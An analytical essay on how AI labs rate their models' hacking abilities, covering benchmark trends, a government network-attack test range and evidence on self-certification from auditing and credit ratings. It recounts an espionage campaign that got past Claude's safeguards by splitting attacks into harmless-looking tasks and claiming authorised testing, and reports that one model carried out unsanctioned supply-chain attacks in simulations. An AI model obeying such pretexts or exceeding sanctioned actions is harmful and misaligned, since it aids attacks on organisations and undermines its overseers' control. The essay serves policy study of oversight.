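Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing, so the index mainly measures that skill.

Epoch AI found it harder to measure progress in finding flaws, because no suitable benchmark still had room for higher scores. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations publicly recorded. The count exceeded the 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, so the organisations may have found more only because they looked harder. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview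 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

Newport's April argument that the ability was not new was therefore largely right about finding flaws but wrong about exploiting them. This difference also supports Anthropic's September decision to let Fable users search source code while still blocking exploit development.

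Epoch AI did not need a lab's permission to write its review, but its index relies on several scores from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications, including results on a benchmark that Anthropic built. A lab that published only its more flattering or more alarming results could shift the index even if Epoch AI made no mistakes.

Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the new models continued a long trend rather than marking a sudden jump. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which depends on industry support and whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The testimony's main example was a programming benchmark. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would reach 87 percent a year later. Leading models were then scoring around 80 percent, and Mythos later scored 93.

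This is weak evidence about hacking because the benchmark measures ordinary software work, and its scores are capped at 100 percent, which leaves little room for a jump to show. AISI tracks hacking more directly. It estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. In May it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded that trend, but it could not yet tell whether a faster trend had begun.

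Meserole had better evidence on finding software flaws. An AI agent found a flaw in the SQLite database during a 2024 US government contest, and Berkeley researchers found 15 zero-days in 2025 with models that are now old. Epoch AI also thought that earlier models were good at finding flaws.

The testimony partly suited the Forum's members, since Meserole advised Congress to build on existing voluntary channels for sharing information instead of creating new institutions. But Meserole also called the risks credible and said nobody should have been surprised. If that is right, the labs had time to prepare, and Anthropic had less excuse for having no cyber threshold in its main policy when Mythos arrived.

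### The December test

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak route, so a model had to find its own way through.

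AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical | Critical |
| Completed runs in which the model took over the network | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
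| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the break-in and the later stages separately in the next version.

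AISI still considers the results a low estimate of what the models can do. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. According to Dunya News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027.

AISI also concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the part of the threshold covering novel attacks on hardened targets. The evidence is strong but incomplete, because the setup error let the models skip part of the break-in, and real companies are hard to attack largely because people are watching for intruders.

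The security company Irregular had been more cautious about the same model in September. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, as OpenAI's system card also reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra succeeded in 59 percent of multi-stage attacks, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion challenges the two models were almost level, at 52 and 51 percent. If those challenges resemble what an attacker must do to escape notice, Astra had improved least at a skill AISI could not test without a team watching for intruders.

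OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, when Irregular's results were mixed and three months before AISI published evidence for the rating, so the rating was early or on time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support OpenAI's decision to rate that model only High, though AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. A government test that OpenAI did not design thus separated the two models the same way OpenAI's ratings did.

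This result counts against the prediction that security revenue makes ratings lag behind outside tests. It doesn't rule out commercial influence in the other direction, because a lab that profits from gated sales might rate a model early. But at least some of the three months passed because AISI had no test hard enough to check the rating until it finished Zero Energy.

AISI's findings on Astra's behaviour are less reassuring. In OpenAI's own test of unauthorised attacks, the model never touched the decoy targets. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both results can be correct, since the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. Still, people who read only the system card would have had too favourable a view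 of the model, and customers had been using it for 25 days before AISI published anything to correct that view.

### An attack before any threshold

Spies used an AI model to break into organisations before OpenAI or Google had rated any model as reaching a cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, described an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing authorised testing for a security company.

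Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

OpenAI did not rate a model High until the following February. AISI's ranges would have given no clear warning either, because no model finished The Last Ones until the following spring.

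The tests missed the danger because they measure what a model can do alone, while the spies supplied judgment wherever Claude needed it. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that early safety frameworks paid too much attention to autonomy. A model that speeds up the steps requiring rare expertise lets skilled attackers pursue more targets, even if it cannot complete an attack by itself. Suppose a team needs ten days of work for each target, and AI does 85 percent of it. The team then needs only a day and a half per target, and can attack between six and seven times as many organisations in the same time.

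The espionage doesn't prove that the labs' ratings were late, because spies could have used a lab's models even if the lab had rated every one honestly. OpenAI's High threshold refers to removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, which is close to what happened, but a few break-ins are far from the deaths or economic losses that OpenAI calls severe harm.

There is reason for some caution about Anthropic's account too. The company published it three months before launching its first security product, argued in it that defenders need the same AI abilities, and did not release the technical traces other security teams needed to check it. But the report was also embarrassing, because the spies had fooled Anthropic's own product. Meserole later told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had all used advanced agents in their operations.

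Irregular makes the most direct claim that the labs were slow. It wrote that its tests had shown models approaching a High-type threshold before any major lab publicly rated a model that way. The claim is plausible but too vague to establish a delay, because Irregular gave no dates or scores and did not say that any model had reached the threshold. It also published the claim after OpenAI's first High rating, and it credited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with comparable thresholds for hacking, which the policy does not contain.

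### How independent the testers are

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it does not need revenue from OpenAI. It still depends on the lab's cooperation, because only OpenAI can supply its models with their safeguards off. AISI has described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", so a lab could respond to an unwelcome report by offering less access next time. There is no evidence that this has happened, and AISI has published results unfavorable to OpenAI, including the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

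Brief access also limits what outsiders can learn before a release. Constantin reported that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and AISI published its findings two weeks later. The model succeeded in twelve runs during those four days, but a model that fails in such a short test might succeed in a longer one, as AISI acknowledges about GPT-5.6 Sol. A short test is therefore more useful for confirming a high rating than a low one.

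Irregular, a private company, works closely with the labs it assesses. It evaluated Astra together with OpenAI and praised OpenAI's commitment to testing and security in its article. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported results on one of Irregular's benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Irregular therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Unlike a credit rating agency, though, it cannot be sure which answer a lab would prefer, because a lab with gated products may be happy for outsiders to call its model dangerous.

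The outside testers, Irregular and AISI, are not fully independent of each other. Irregular helped AISI build its advanced hacking challenges, and the two have published joint research on how much computing power such tests need. Irregular sorts its real-world challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. If Irregular misjudges what makes a challenge hard, AISI may repeat the error, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between organisations that had worked separately.

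Contracts and safety both affect what testers may publish. Irregular withheld the technical details of the zero-days that Astra found because other people could have used them before a fix was ready. Commercial secrecy is harder to defend. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI was using the benchmark, which was unrelated to hacking, to advertise a model's ability while many readers assumed that the benchmark was independent.

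In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that self-assessment "is not enough". It wants each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. The evaluator could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had treated it, as long as it protected confidential information.

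Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding tester, a problem Skreta and Veldkamp identified in credit ratings. It suggested that public agencies could rate evaluators and assign them to companies at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Researchers have tested similar changes in other industries, where results are easier to measure.

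### What the law checks

A law can require a lab to follow its own published framework, or it can give someone else the power to decide whether the lab's rating is right. If a law only requires labs to follow their own frameworks, a lab with a loose threshold can comply easily.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires labs to follow their own safety frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what OpenAI pledged in subsidised access to its security products and support.

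The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that knowingly gave a false rating could therefore break the law, but a team that chose the more convenient of two defensible readings of a test probably would not. Commercial motives are most likely to affect ratings through that kind of choice.

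The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow for hacking. It covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight and it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The 2025 espionage would fall far short of those figures, and the human attackers' involvement might exclude it anyway.

Under such a law, an attorney general deciding the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would have to determine what OpenAI's framework required, but not whether that requirement was good enough. The complaint does not appear to have led to a public penalty. This kind of enforcement can also encourage companies to make vague promises, which carry less legal risk than precise ones. Google removed the tenfold figure from its cyber threshold three months after the California law took effect, although there is no evidence that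 the law was the reason.

The European Union comes closer to checking the labs' ratings. Its code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must assess the risk of cyberattacks and send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before selling it in Europe. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for an evaluator and found none. Both exceptions leave the company some discretion, and the second could apply often because there are so few testers in the field.

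Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, appoint experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore reject a lab's rating based on evidence it gathers. It has had these powers only since August 2026, and it does not appear to have publicly used them to challenge a cyber rating.

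The US government stopped sales of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it used export controls, which did not require it to show that Anthropic had misjudged its models or broken its framework. Besides protecting the public from careless labs, better checks can protect a lab from hasty government action. If weaker models could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5, as Anthropic argued, an outside technical review might have prevented an unnecessary suspension.

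### Proposals for stronger checks

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a lab that skips an outside test can say the test was not appropriate.

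Anthropic's June proposals go further. They would make large developers assess four risks, including offensive hacking. Anthropic was asking the government to treat as potentially catastrophic a risk for which its own main policy had no threshold. Developers would certify each year only that they had followed their own frameworks. An outside evaluator would check the risk rating in a published review. If the lab or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, an agency might fine the company or stop it from releasing more models.

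Anthropic's optional limits on the agency include a rule that would prevent officials from acting on their own assessment of the risk. This would guard against political interference, but if a lab and its evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could challenge the rating only if it found fault with the evaluator or the process. The evaluator's independence would therefore be very important.

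Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a tougher law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab could see the tests it set aside and the drafts of its reasoning, which AISI cannot see in a four-day visit. But the evaluators could grow close to the people they are supposed to check.

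| Measure | Who judges the lab's rating | What can follow if the rating is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The lab | A penalty for misleading statements, but not for a reasonable error in good faith |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The lab, usually an outside evaluator, and the Commission if it chooses | Orders to restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
| Paris Call | The lab, with outside testing "where appropriate" | No set penalty |
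| Anthropic's June proposals | The lab and an evaluator who publishes a review | Fines or a block on new models, under some options |
| Amodei's November proposals | The lab and outside testers, including some inside the lab | A government block on risky training |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge fits this plan better than a voluntary framework, because a law could keep competitors out, which Stigler's theory predicts an established industry will want. Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a new company cannot. A compulsory wait could also protect whichever lab is ahead, if its rivals must wait too.

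But other details count against the charge. Anthropic's June proposals would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so most newcomers would be exempt. The company also proposed that following the rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits, although that protection is one of the more valuable benefits an industry can get from regulation. And compulsory outside testing would reduce a lab's control over its own ratings. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a possible benefit to Anthropic is not enough, and Sacks would still have to show that the plan departs from the public interest. His case would be stronger if Anthropic lobbied to extend the rules to small competitors, or to keep the right to choose and pay its own evaluators.

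## Measured effects of self-certification in other industries

The best evidence on what happens when a company pays its own evaluators comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at randomly selected factories, left the usual arrangement in place at others, and checked the auditors' measurements at both. Researchers studying car inspections, credit ratings, accounting and food safety could not assign evaluators at random, but some of the conflicts of interest they examined are closer to those of AI labs.

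### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit team may take on at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm may serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can remove the licence of an auditor who files false reports. Despite these rules, Duflo and colleagues infer from audit prices that auditors often skipped measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in their study.

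The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
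4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to factories that still chose and paid their own auditors. The table gives approximate results for both groups. "Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

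| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne dust just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne dust just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations where the factory was not paying them, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

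About six months after the last audits, factories with assigned auditors also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

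The experiment's main weakness is that it tested all four changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work, or take a bribe.

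Anthropic's June proposals for AI evaluators include random assignment and payment from a common fund, but not backchecks, in which a second team would rerun a random sample of each evaluator's tests on the same model. Backchecks are practical for many hacking tests because a program can check whether an exploit works.

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. They tentatively estimated that their own reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced a benefit of $7,300. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, they later promoted the findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

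### Car inspections and competition

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied emissions tests in New York State, where private garages, petrol stations and car dealers test cars for a fee that the state sets. A garage cannot charge more for a pass, but passing a car can help it keep a customer who may spend thousands of dollars a year on servicing and repairs. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the next year. The garage's conflict of interest resembles an AI lab's because the money at stake comes from another part of the business.

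The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. After controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional competitor corresponded to stations passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

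Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers made stations more lenient. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those run by police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, or for cars from the 2001 model year onward, whose tests are harder to rig. Newly opened stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition much more strongly than established ones. But Bennett and colleagues had no second test of each car, so they could only infer false passes from patterns in the pass rates.

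The conflict of interest may do more harm than an effect of one car in a hundred suggests. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines more than 15 million inspections in Chile of cars at least ten years old. The Chilean government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market, so the researchers could observe what happened when a monopoly ended. When a competitor entered, existing stations' pass rate for emissions rose by about 5 percentage points from 90 percent, which means they rejected about half as many cars as before. The rise was largest where the newcomer ended a monopoly, and further competitors added little.

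Air monitors in the affected markets recorded about 20 percent more pollution after a competitor entered. But the government usually added competitors because the number of cars was growing, which could itself have raised pollution, so the pass-rate figure is more reliable than the pollution figure.

The researchers also applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several inspection companies. They found that competition had almost no effect there, even though the emissions readings showed clear signs of misconduct. The effect measured in New York may be small for the same reason, since most stations there already had rivals. Comparisons between AI labs could mislead in the same way. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all become more lenient because of their security businesses, there might be no difference between the lab with the largest such business and the lab with the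 smallest.

Barahona and colleagues also cite a more direct comparison from California, where state officials rejected cars at more than twice the rate that private stations did. The researchers would prefer to give each local market to one company and have companies compete for the contract. The equivalent in AI would be to assign each lab a single evaluator, so that the lab could not choose the most lenient one.

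Inspectors can also cancel out a stricter limit. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. It also found that the number of results dropped abruptly at the legal limit. A lab avoiding a rating might likewise keep finding its models just short of the threshold, wherever the threshold was. Google has reported at least twice that a model set off its cyber alert without reaching the threshold, but two models are far too few to tell avoidance from an alert that is working properly.

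### Who pays for a bond rating

Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of company bonds until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued them. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before Standard & Poor's made the change. Afterward, Standard & Poor's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

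Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. The rise occurred only for bonds that were likely to bring the agency higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Because the study compares ratings of the same bond, the rise cannot be explained by bonds becoming safer. But the study covers a single switch by one agency, and a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate.

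*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a reply published in 2014, makes that second objection. It found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those that charged investors. The higher ratings may therefore have been better informed. AI labs could defend their own ratings similarly, since they know their models better than any outsider.

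Charging investors for credit ratings, instead of the companies being rated, may change the direction of bias in the ratings without removing it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward their investor client's position. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

### When a rating has expensive consequences

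A lab that rates a model as dangerous has to pay for delay and safeguards, a cost the earlier worked example called *D*. Credit ratings can be used to measure whether such costs affect the rater's judgment, because some loan contracts raise the borrower's interest rate if its credit rating falls. On a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. A rating agency that cared only about accuracy would ignore this difference.

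*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. When that cost rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26 percent of the average. Agencies were also slower to make the expensive downgrades, and were especially reluctant when the client was one of their most profitable.

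A company that expects to do well may accept a harsh penalty for a downgrade because it doubts there will be one, so borrowers do not choose these contracts at random. Herpfer and Maturana addressed this by comparing the same loan at times when a downgrade would have cost the borrower different amounts. They also looked at a collapse in commodity prices, which hurt some borrowers so visibly that they could hardly have hidden the damage from the rating agencies. The pattern held in both tests. They acknowledge that any one of their tests could have another explanation but think it unlikely that a single alternative explains them all.

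If AI labs behave like these agencies, harsher consequences for a dangerous rating will make them slower to give it, while milder consequences will produce more accurate ratings but protect the public less. One way to avoid this tradeoff is to keep the consequences strict and have the rating given by someone who does not face them.

The credit rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's settled with the US government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and renewed their commitments to quality. But Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies' reluctance to make expensive downgrades was largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after the settlements.

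### Judgment added to a formal model

AI labs run tests and then apply judgment to the results, and a credit rating agency did much the same with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). These are pools of loans and other debts that a bank divides into slices, so that losses fall on the riskiest slice first. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each one, it compares the share that the agency's formula would have rated AAA, the safest category, with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

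The agency's adjustments increased the AAA share in 84 percent of cases and added 12.1 percentage points on average. The fifth of CDOs that the formula rated least favourably received the largest increases. The formula would have rated 42.6 percent of their value AAA, but the agency rated 69.4 percent AAA. Managers' experience and extra protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades later. Griffin and Tang reported the same pattern in the version they published in 2012.

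The data came from one agency, and most of the downgrades happened in a single financial crisis. Griffin and Tang also did not compare the adjustments with the agency's fees, so they could not show that it was trying to please its clients. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, points more directly to commercial pressure. It reports that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's also defaulted more often than slices rated by only one, so a second agency's rating gave investors little protection.

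Duflo and colleagues also cite another paper by Griffin and Tang, which found that a rating agency's surveillance team, responsible for monitoring CDOs after their sale, made more accurate judgments than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. A lab could copy this by having a group with no part in a launch rate the model again a few months later and publish any disagreement.

The lab decisions that are easiest to check have mostly been in the opposite direction from the CDO adjustments. OpenAI's first High rating and the higher risk estimate in Anthropic's August report were both precautions. But labs may have less reason to disclose their use of judgment when it keeps a rating low than when it raises one. Readers could compare the two kinds of decision only if labs stated, for every model, what rating the tests alone would have produced.

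### Panels that the manufacturer chooses

US food companies may decide for themselves that an additive is "generally recognized as safe" without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined all 451 decisions that companies voluntarily reported between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22 percent of them, an employee of a consulting firm made 13 percent, and an expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants made 64 percent. No company used a standing panel chosen by a third party.

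One person served on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 of the panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts. A critic in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* defended the busiest expert as a distinguished toxicologist and former editor of a leading journal. The people best able to judge an additive may also hope for the next appointment. Testing AI models for hacking presents the same difficulty because few organisations can do it.

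Of these studies, the one by Neltner and colleagues is the weakest evidence of harm, because they counted financial ties without checking whether any decision was wrong. They acknowledge that a conflict of interest doesn't prove bias. They also could not examine decisions that companies had not disclosed, which covered an estimated 1,000 additives. Some of the authors worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which promoted the findings in *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013).

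Neltner and colleagues also describe a case in which companies made no safety determination, a separate problem from biased panels. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was safe, and none had. Under self-certification, a company can skip this step, and outsiders may not notice until someone is hurt.

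### Auditors who also sell consulting

An accounting firm that sells consulting to a company it audits is the closest parallel to an AI lab with a security business. Critics fear that the firm will accept doubtful accounts to protect its consulting income. In both cases, the incentive comes from other sales that depend on the judgment, rather than from a fee for the judgment itself.

*The Relation Between Auditor's Fees* (Johnson, Nelson and Frankel, 2002) used company filings from February to June 2001 that showed how much each company paid its auditor for the audit and for other services. The study looked for two signs that a company might have adjusted its profits, which were profits that just met or beat stock analysts' forecasts and large discretionary accruals. Discretionary accruals are accounting entries that depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

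Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed both signs more often, but they were no more likely to meet other profit targets, which weakens the case. In the journal version, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson added that companies paying higher audit fees showed fewer signs of adjustment. A large payment to the auditor therefore did not predict trouble by itself, and the type of service seemed to matter.

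MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to have lower stock returns on the day they disclosed those fees. The researchers considered this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for less reliable audits.

Ashbaugh et al. challenged all of these results. After adjusting the accruals for each company's performance, they got different results from Frankel and colleagues. They found no significant link between auditors' fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts, and their results for stock returns also differed. They concluded that the original findings depended on research design choices, and that there was no systematic evidence that consulting work had compromised auditors.

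Adjusting for performance is reasonable, because a fast-growing company may buy more consulting and also have larger accruals for innocent reasons. But both sides relied on indirect signs and did not observe whether an auditor had knowingly approved false accounts, so harm from consulting is possible but unproven. The same question would be harder to settle for AI labs, because there are only a few of them and they do not disclose their security revenue, whereas these researchers had disclosed fees and a large set of companies.

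US lawmakers acted before researchers agreed. Duflo and colleagues note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the later Dodd-Frank reforms restricted the other services auditors and rating agencies could sell to the companies they judged. A similar rule could stop an AI evaluator from selling other services to the lab it evaluates. It would help with ratings the lab gives itself only if the lab also had to separate its raters from its security business.

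### Bias without dishonesty

Auditors who report pollution readings they never took do so knowingly, but those who try to be fair can also be biased. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Loewenstein and others suggesting that the human mind cannot judge a client neutrally once an auditor has become closely tied to what that client wants. On this view, an auditor who wants to keep a client looks harder for reasons to accept the client's figures than to reject them, and sincerely believes the result.

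The Gujarat experiment shows that better incentives can overcome much of the distortion, whatever its cause. Even assigned auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit, perhaps because some were still cheating or had kept old habits.

Penalties for false statements would not address unconscious bias at AI labs, but limiting what raters know might reduce it. For example, a lab could have people score the records of a hacking test without telling them which model produced the records or how close that model was to a threshold.

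### How well reputation restrains judges

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* cites several studies that found that credit ratings depend on who pays. This is its response to defenders of the rating agencies, who argue that reputation keeps agencies honest because their business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it.

Reputation seems to have some effect. Rating agencies that charged issuers became more accurate, which is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasing clients. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But false reports were still common there, and rating agencies continued to avoid expensive downgrades after their failures in the financial crisis had become public.

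One reason may be that only some customers can tell when a judgment is unreliable. When a downgrade would cost more, the rating agency has a stronger reason to avoid it. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged about 6 percent more interest above the base rate when this cost was one standard deviation higher. Investors who later bought the loans, and who tended to know less than the banks, did not demand the same compensation. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them faster.

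AI labs' customers may divide in the same way. A large bank's security team can test a model and judge the lab's rating for itself, while a small water utility probably has to accept the rating. The people most exposed to a wrong rating may not be customers, so they could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

### How far the results apply to cyber ratings

Gujarat limited airborne dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could check a reading by measuring the same chimney a week later. Researchers can repeat an AI lab's hacking tests in much the same way, but they can't determine from a repeated test how many hardened systems count as the "many" that OpenAI's Critical threshold requires. Repeat checks could therefore catch a false test score more easily than a final judgment skewed in the lab's favour.

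Researchers also need many judgments to separate bias from chance. Bennett and colleagues had 28 million car inspections, while OpenAI rated only about a dozen major models between August 2025 and November 2026. If raters' adjustments were equally likely to go either way, 84 percent of 916 adjustments would practically never go the same way by chance. With six adjustments, at least five would go in a given direction about 11 percent of the time, so that pattern in a lab's ratings would be weak evidence of bias.

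The standard for judging also stayed the same in the older industries during most studies. AI labs, however, revise their frameworks and replace their tests while their models improve, so a change in ratings can have several causes.

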